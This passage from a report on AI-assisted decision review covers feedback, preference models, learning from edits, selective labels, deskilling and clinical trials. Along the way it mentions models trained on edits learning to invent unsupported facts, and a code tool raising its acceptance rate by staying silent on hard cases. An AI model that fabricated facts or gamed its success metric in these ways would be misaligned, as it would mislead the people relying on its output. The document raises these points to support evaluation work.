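A bank could therefore base its list of override reasons on what someone would have to fix, rather than include reasons like "officer approved override", which nobody could do much with. "A figure is wrong" would go to the data team, and "I know something the model doesn't" might justify a new field. "This policy doesn't fit the case" would go to whoever sets lending rules, and "I weigh the facts differently" would call for a second opinion.

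### Correcting a rule or retraining a classifier

The simplest use of feedback is to correct a written rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. The alert responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list, instead of the diagnosis that had brought the patient to hospital. A high override rate shows an engineer where to look for such faults. One clear comment can then be enough to identify the fault, because the engineer can check the comment against the rule.

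A classifier, which sorts cases into categories such as "repay" and "default", has no single line to correct. Developers usually retrain it on past cases, using the final answers or outcomes as labels. But a label doesn't record which part of the case mattered. If the officer changes "refuse" to "approve" because of the car loan, the model may instead associate approval with the customer's age or postcode.

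In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let people correct a program's reasons as well as its answers. The program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders and showed which words it had used to sort them. People could add a word, remove one, or drag a bar to make a word count for more.

The program estimates how strongly a word indicates a folder by counting the word's appearances there and adding a small number of imaginary ones, usually one. Suppose "goalie" has appeared once in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. With one imaginary appearance in each folder, the counts are 2 and 1. If a user raises the imaginary count for hockey to 9, the counts become 10 and 1. Ignoring differences in the folders' total word counts, the word now favours hockey by ten to one instead of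 two to one. The program also rescales the correction as new messages arrive so that its effect doesn't gradually fade.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with only ten labelled messages. About half could only label more messages, while the rest could also correct the words.

| | Labels only | Labels and word corrections |
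|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Correcting words worked better than only labelling messages in the program people used, which considered only a short list of words. It also helped people understand the classifier, and those who corrected words scored 52% higher on a test of how it made its predictions. But when the researchers later rebuilt the classifiers using every word, those from the group that had only labelled messages did better, because that group had supplied almost four times as many labels.

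Corrections to a model's reasons are therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as with a new type of loan. A bank with thousands of repaid loans would probably learn more from those loans than from corrections. Before correcting a factor, the bank should also preview the effect on past cases, as it would for a new threshold.

### Fitting a preference model

A draft letter usually has no single right version, so the bank may only know which of two drafts an officer preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If draft A has score *r*_A and draft B has score *r*_B, then

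P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

With *r*_A = 1.2 and *r*_B = 0.4, this gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69, so officers should choose A about 69% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would leave the 69% unchanged.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the officers' choices most likely. If officers choose A over B in 69 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is ln(69/31) = 0.8. If B also scores 0.8 higher than a third draft, C, the model predicts that officers would choose A over C 83% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. To train a language model, developers usually have a second model estimate the score from the text, so that it can also score drafts no officer has seen.

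The scores are relative, so the better of two unacceptable letters still gets the higher score. The formula also gives each draft one score for all officers. If half the officers always choose the short letter and half always choose the long one, the two letters get equal scores, and the model gives each officer a 50% chance of choosing either, even though every officer's choice is entirely predictable.

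### Learning from edits

When an officer edits a draft, the bank gets a paired choice without asking for one, since she presumably prefers her version to the original. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to use such an edit:

- as a target, by training the model to write the edited text;
- as a preference, by training it to favour the edited text over the draft;
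- as a cost, by training it to write drafts that need fewer changes.

Training the model on the officer's final text works best if she corrects everything. If she fixes the interest rate but leaves a clumsy paragraph, the model also learns from that paragraph. Training it to prefer her version to the draft only requires her version to be better.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods by using language models to simulate users who edited summaries and emails to suit hidden preferences. They measured how many word changes a user still had to make, as a fraction of the draft's length. For summaries, this fraction was 0.95 with the original model. Training on thorough edits reduced it to 0.54 with the target method but raised it to 1.08 with the preference method. Training on partial edits barely reduced it with the target method (0.93) and reduced it somewhat more with the preference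 method (0.83). For emails, the preference method did better with both kinds of edit.

Combining the two methods in one training run reduced the figure for summaries to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones. This is a good reason to keep both the draft and the final text, though real officers are less consistent than simulated ones.

A more basic problem with the cost method is that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a loan term from 84 months to 48 changes one number, while rewriting a polite opening may change twenty words. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found something similar in simulated consultations. Doctors often edited an AI's notes, mostly to shorten and tidy them, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care the notes described.

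How much a draft is edited also depends on the reviewer. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 clinicians (13.5%) made very large changes to AI drafts, while four left theirs almost untouched. If the bank gives every edit equal weight in training, a few heavy editors may determine the style of everyone's drafts.

The most serious danger is that an edit may contain information that wasn't in the model's inputs. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 medical notes that an AI had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians added information that the model's inputs didn't support. For instance, a doctor may have seen a new test result and added it to the note. If the developer trains the model to produce the edited note from the old inputs, the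 model may learn to make up test results.

The researchers simulated edits to hospital summaries, using content from summaries that clinicians had written, and trained three models on the edited versions. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians', but they also contained more statements that the patients' notes didn't support. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 split each edit into single changes and mark the unsupported ones, which they reversed before training. The models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the notes.

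Nurse practitioners compared one set of summaries for ten patients and, in eight cases, judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. With the filter, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the original's in nine cases. The filter isn't very precise, since for one of the three models it matched clinicians' judgments of support on only 78% of changes. A reason code could do some of the filtering more simply. If the officer clicks "I know something the model doesn't" when she adds that a customer has started a new job, the bank can leave the addition out of training.

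The best evidence from actual use comes from software development. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud on the code that developers eventually kept. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the acceptance rate was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one.

The company reported these figures itself and measured success by acceptance. The share of code that the AI wrote increased much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The training also taught the model when to suggest nothing, and skipping the hard places raises a tool's acceptance rate even if its suggestions are no better. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround, rather than the best solution.

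### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later outcomes would be better labels than acceptances, but the bank has none for the customers it refused, a gap that also limited its previews of new thresholds. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees only how the people it hired perform. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test.

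Suppose 200 self-employed applicants look the same in the bank's data. Officers approve 50 of them because they have letters confirming long contracts, and 45 of the 50 repay. Of the 150 they refuse, 90 would have repaid. The repayment rate across all 200 would therefore have been 67.5%, but the bank's records show 90% because they cover only the approved loans. A model trained on those records without the letters will give every such applicant a 10% risk of default, just low enough for approval under the bank's 10% limit. On the 150 applicants it would previously have refused, the bank would lose €270,000 through 60 defaults and earn €45,000 from the other 90.

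As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes, the bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but its data show repayment only for applicants an officer expected to repay. The model in effect predicts repayment for that group, and more records of the same kind don't help. When officers act on facts missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible answers instead of a single figure.

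*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between officers can narrow the gap. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 200 similar applicants to a strict officer and 200 to a lenient one. The strict officer approves 100, of whom 95 repay. The lenient one approves 160, of whom 144 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, her additional 60 customers include about 49 who repay, or 82%. The bank can now estimate the repayment rate for some of the people the strict officer would refuse, but not for the 40 in each group whom both would refuse.

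*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) fills in some missing labels with the decisions of experts who consistently agree. Its example is a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for the reports that staff decide to pursue. The method did best in all but one of the paper's simulated situations. The risk is that experts may agree because they share a bias, which the model would then learn as fact.

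The bank could also approve a few applicants at random whom it would normally refuse. With the same €500 profit per repaid loan and €4,500 loss per default as before, each customer with a 15% default risk would cost it €250 on average. At a 35% risk, the average cost would be €1,250, and more than a third of the customers would end up with debts they couldn't repay. Random approvals therefore make most sense for small loans to applicants whose risk is just above the threshold.

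### Getting feedback that the bank can trust

For acceptances, the most direct remedy is a random audit, like the one that checks routing. Each audited case gets a *blind second review*, in which another officer judges it without seeing the AI's answer or the first officer's. The evidence from Schroeder and colleagues shows why the second officer shouldn't see the AI's answer.

In the example with 950 confirmed recommendations, the bank might audit 100 of them and find five errors. That suggests about 48 errors in all 950. Adding the 50 that reviewers had already caught gives 98 errors and an estimated accuracy of about 90%. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from 84% to 93%, but even 93% is below the 95% acceptance rate. At four minutes a file, the audit takes slightly more than one officer's daily reviewing time. The second officer makes mistakes too, so a third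 person should settle any disagreement before the bank counts it as an error.

To save time, the bank can ask officers for reasons only when they disagree with the model. The officers check 360 applications a day and overturn the model's recommendation on 72 of them. If giving a reason takes 30 seconds, explaining only those 72 decisions takes 36 minutes a day, compared with three hours for all 360.

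If reviewers have to record a correction, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% without the extra step). A bank that worries mostly about missed errors should still keep the reason to one click and let the officer add details after she has submitted her decision. It could also ask what she checked on a random tenth of acceptances, which at 30 seconds each would take about 14 minutes a day.

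People also need some evidence that their feedback is used. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which users stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it. EluciDebug therefore marked every change in its predictions with an arrow, highlighted messages that had switched folders and let users undo their corrections to words. People who could correct the words rated the program more helpful than those who could only label messages (4.8 versus 4.3 out of 6) and didn't report a heavier workload.

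A bank could similarly tell an officer that her correction to one credit report had changed the recommendation on 14 other open files, and let her check them. That would show her the effect of her feedback, but she would need outcome feedback to learn whether her decision was right. When the bank retrains its model on thousands of decisions, it can't trace any one change to her correction. It can still report which faults officers flagged most often, which of those it has fixed, and why it didn't fix the others.

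## Showing reviewers how their decisions turned out

*Outcome feedback* means telling the reviewer afterwards what the correct answer was. The loan officer sees a file and the model's recommendation, makes her decision, and later learns whether the customer repaid. She then adjusts when she relies on the model. After enough files, she may notice that the model is usually right about salaried employees but often wrong about the self-employed.

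This takes more files than people might expect. Suppose she is right about 80% of self-employed applicants and the model about 60%, and their errors are independent. After 20 such files, there is still an 11% chance that the model has been right at least as often as she has. After 80 files, the chance is below 1%. If she reviews 90 files a day and one in ten applicants is self-employed, she needs about nine working days to see 80 of them, and longer to learn from them if the outcomes don't arrive immediately.

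### What makes an outcome useful

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people learn more easily when feedback is accurate and prompt and when they can see features that predict the right answer. (This is not the paper that analyzed ten datasets, discussed in the first section.) For example, if the file doesn't show who is self-employed, the officer can learn how often the model is wrong but not when it is likely to be wrong.

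Reviewers can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate outcome, because outcomes depend partly on luck. The bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%, yet 85 of every 100 customers with a 15% risk would repay. An officer who approves a few of them will mostly see good results and may decide that the limit is too strict. The mistake shows up only in the total, since 100 such loans would cost the bank €25,000 at the average loss of €250 per customer from the previous section.

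In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) agree with Fok and Weld that researchers should judge a decision by the information available at the time, not by how it turned out. The bank should therefore show officers the results and costs for groups of similar loans, as well as the outcomes of single files.

### What experiments with feedback found

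In most experiments on AI advice, participants never learn whether they were right. Berger and colleagues recoded the 74 papers from an earlier meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback during the main task. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

They then compared results with and without feedback. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is how many standard deviations better the pair performed than whichever member did better alone, so a positive value means synergy.

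| Experimental conditions | Results pooled | Average *g* (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among experiments with explanations, those that also gave feedback scored 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference where there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because an officer who sees "existing debts" given as the reason for ten refusals, and then learns that four of them relied on outdated credit reports, knows to check how recent the reports are next time. Without that feedback, the explanation may only make the refusals more convincing.

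But none of the 74 papers tested the same task with and without feedback, so this is a correlation. The 24 results with both features come from just four papers, whose tasks or participants may have been unusual in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the 12 factors that the earlier meta-analysis had considered, and the association with feedback stayed in the same direction, but this adjustment can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

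The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so the evidence that feedback produces synergy is weaker than the evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with worse results. People can raise a negative *g* to zero by learning that the AI is better than they are and following it, but to get above zero they have to learn which of its answers to reject. In three datasets that recorded every case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals.

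However, most papers report only average performance, which combines people's early mistakes with whatever they had learned by the end. These averages may therefore understate how much feedback helps.

### Experiments that people couldn't solve

Hullman and colleagues object to the way many experiments diagnose bad decisions. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition.

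One of their examples is an imagined study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its delay warnings are right 80% of the time. If only 10% are delayed, the warnings are right 31% of the time, and a participant who ignores one has probably chosen well. A researcher who counts her as underrelying whenever the flight turns out late is judging her by an outcome she didn't know when she decided.

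Feedback after each flight would let her learn the delay rate, although Hullman and colleagues warn that people learn little from a single case, so such experiments need many cases. Comparisons between two interfaces are still valid despite their criticism, because if people randomly assigned to one display make fewer errors, that display helped. But the criticism weakens claims that the remaining errors show bias, and it doesn't establish how well people would do with the missing information.

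### Physicians who saw the evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most physicians failed to learn from feedback that contradicted an AI. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

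The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
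| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the error. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the AI was right, but more of the first group recovered because she had given more of them the drug. To see the error, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

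The correct ratings of 50 and 0 are the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. Some physicians may instead have rated how often treated patients recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6. That would make them less wrong about the drug than they appear, but it wouldn't explain why they rated it so much lower for the other group.

Trust in the AI doesn't explain much either. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, that participants reported their own profession, and that nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. A doctor who assumes that a hospital has tested its software has some reason to trust it over the results of 60 patients. The experiments also had no group without feedback,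 so they can't show whether the physicians learned anything from the recoveries.

### Two kinds of feedback

The feedback was different, so these results don't directly conflict. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues counted as giving outcome feedback, people learned the correct response after a case, so they could see whether the AI had been right. The physicians learned only whether a patient had recovered, which doesn't show whether the label was correct or what would have happened if the physician had decided differently. They had to work that out from four groups of patients, without a running tally, and their own decisions determined how many patients were in each group.

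The loan officer's situation is closer to that of the physicians. If she approves most customers the model labels safe and few of those it labels risky, she will see many more repaid loans among the "safe" ones even if the labels don't predict repayment. The bank could show her the repayment rate for each label among the customers she approved. Vinas and colleagues didn't test whether a summary like this would have changed the physicians' minds, but it would at least remove the need to keep count.

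### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Loan officers rarely get prompt feedback of either kind. A five-year loan can default in its fourth year, and refused customers have no outcome. By the time a loan defaults, the officer has handled thousands of other files and the bank may have replaced the model. The feedback should therefore come with the stored record of the case, so that she doesn't distrust the current model because of a fault in the previous one.

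Quicker signals can partly substitute for a missing outcome. A call to the lender can show within a day whether a customer has paid off his car loan, and a missed payment in the first three months is an early warning of default. A blind second review gives the officer another judgment to compare with her own. None of these is the outcome itself, since a customer who has paid off his car loan may still default.

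### Planting cases with known answers

A bank can avoid the wait by adding cases with known answers to the queue. Anthropic did something similar when it put a dangerous command among its testers' approval requests. Airports have used a version of this method, called *threat image projection*, for over twenty years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, she learns at once whether the threat was planted. If she misses a planted threat, she is notified (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

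Planting threats also makes them less rare, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The results serve as a test of each screener, and the EU requires extra training for those who score below a set threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked how good this test is, using 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

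*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

It therefore takes about 390 images to raise 0.7 to 0.9, the level that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job. The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. This is good evidence that planted cases measure skill, but the study didn't test whether the feedback improves it.

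If 2% of the lender's 360 daily reviews were planted, each officer would see about nine planted files a week. She would need 11 weeks to reach 100 and most of a year to reach 390, assuming that the figures for bags also apply to loan files. The lender could use the scores to plan training for the whole team much sooner than it could fairly judge one officer.

The airport's test counts only the threats that screeners find, so someone who flagged every bag would get a perfect score. A bank that planted only wrong recommendations would have the same problem and might teach its officers to reject everything. It should plant correct recommendations too, so that it can estimate both *d′* and *c*.

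Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible flaws in the inserted images could make the method less effective. A screener might learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. The best cases for the bank to plant are therefore old files that the model got wrong, with the names changed. Officers should know that the queue contains tests, and the software must remove each one before it triggers a letter or a payment.

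### Losing the skill to work alone

Regular use of AI may also weaken the judgment that reviewers need when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, looking only at colonoscopies done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

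Once the AI was in use, the centres randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The doctors therefore weren't saving the easy patients for unaided work. But the comparison over time wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with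 the AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained after removal.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to a reviewer who uses AI every day. The Norwegian trial was also small, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

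The less experienced doctors didn't clearly keep their gain. The AI marked growths while they were looking, so they couldn't know which ones they would have missed. If they gave an unaided answer first, then saw the AI's marks and the laboratory result, they would find out.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for this loss of skill. The bank can at least watch for it by regularly repeating the test on old loans without the model's answers. If it then shows officers the outcomes, the test also serves as practice. But the bank would need about 770 files before and another 770 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a small decline, such as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 74%. At four minutes a file, each round would take just over two days of the whole team's reviewing time.

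## Whether AI-assisted review improves decisions, in experiments and at work

The test on old loans can tell a bank whether its officers are losing skill. To find out whether their review of the model's recommendations leads to better lending, the bank has to compare officers who use the model with officers who don't, and with the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that reported all three scores. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. (These come from the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues later recoded for feedback.)

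| Comparison | Average *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| The same, for creating text, images and the like | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
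| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

A positive *g* means augmentation in the first row and synergy in the others.

People clearly did better with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen person with AI outscores a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But on average, a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came from decisions among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, which made up about 85% of the results. On the same comparison, results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions, but the average for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and may be due to chance.

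### Who is better alone

The last two rows of the table differ by one standard deviation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that kept the screen, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. In one task, people looked for fake hotel reviews (this experiment is separate from the hotel-review dataset in the first section), and in another they classified photographs of birds.

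| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Conflicts that people resolved correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Conflicts they would have got right by always siding with the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

The last two rows are a rough calculation that assumes independent errors, as in the thousand-loan example. With birds, people did much better than they would have by always trusting themselves, so they must have recognised many cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. With hotel reviews, they would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation.

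Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment mattered in over 95% of the systems they studied, because the person made the final decision. Their suggestion fits the earlier finding that answering first helps mainly when reviewers can often get the case right by themselves.

Another reason is simpler and applies even without a difference in judgment. When a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has only five errors to correct in every hundred cases, but could wrongly change any of the other 95 answers. As models improve, more tasks will move from the row where the person is better to the row where the AI is better. An officer who could improve on a 2021 model's decisions may only make its successor's worse, unless she has information that the new model lacks.

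### Why the average doesn't settle the case for one screen

The results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen at one bank with one model.

The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues provides even less evidence about particular interface features. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay them less attention. But the analysis compares all experiments that had an explanation with all those that didn't, so it groups a list of important words with a route drawn through a maze, which a person can check in seconds. A feature that works only when designed well could easily show no average effect. Only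 three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be well below or well above zero.

Most of the papers also came out before large language models were in common use, so the systems they tested are old by the standards of AI. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, reviewed studies up to 2024 and identified 24 factors that influence joint performance and one another. These factors help explain the variation, but the review is qualitative and doesn't estimate an average effect.

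More recent experiments point to specific mistakes people make when they combine the AI's answer with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both drew on overlapping evidence.

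The second mistake is easy to make with loans. Suppose an officer starts with even odds and, after reading the file, puts a customer's chance of defaulting at 80%. The model's estimate is also 80%. If she and the model used independent evidence, she should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by the model's 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If both estimates came from the same two late payments, the model's estimate adds no new information, and the chance is still 80%.

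In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, cases should go to a person alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI. Deciding who handles each case would then matter more than anything on the review screen. But that is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of work, and the radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did improve.

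In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mostly because they overrated the precision of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a confident recommendation can make a reviewer's own contribution worse without persuading her to follow it.

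### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Experiments like these last about an hour, and the participants' decisions affect nobody. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult with real patients. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice instead of a full medical degree. The officer types notes, orders tests, enters a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. Whenever she finishes one of these entries, the language model GPT-4o reviews it. She therefore gives her own answer before she sees the AI's recommendation, which comments on that answer.

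The comment has three levels. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges it. She can then change her decision or keep it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Developers added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. They also relaxed the rule for red alerts about incomplete patient histories because these alerts had interrupted officers too often.

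Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 officers in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report for the study's main period.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
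|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

By these figures, the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. The error rates are uncertain because physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between two physicians who rated the same treatment was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement shouldn't favour either group, since the physicians couldn't tell which group a visit came from.

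A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only the officers' notes. The tool reads those notes and prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study, officers who had it typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. An officer who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer would have looked careless to the physicians. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping, though that less easily explains the drop in wrong prescriptions.

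The AI's colours also predicted errors only roughly. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the AI's last comment on the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green. For the choice of tests, the colour didn't predict errors at all.

In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it, whose alerts Penda recorded but didn't display. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and told each officer how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among officers without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, and it probably helped, but Penda also made the tool faster during that month, and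 nobody randomised the coaching. The 4% and 13% estimates are also imprecise enough that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool. They apparently learned to avoid problems before the AI flagged them, although part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that the AI wouldn't flag.

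The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which works out to about 45 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

Error rates and notes are *process measures*, which describe how well people did their work. *Outcome measures*, such as MASAI's count of interval cancers or a bank's count of defaults, describe what happened to the patient or customer. Process measures show effects sooner and need fewer cases, but a better process is valuable only if it leads to better outcomes.

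In the first Penda study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said in a call eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference may be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

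The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a stronger outcome measure. It randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the cases and counted treatment failures in the 14 days after enrolment.
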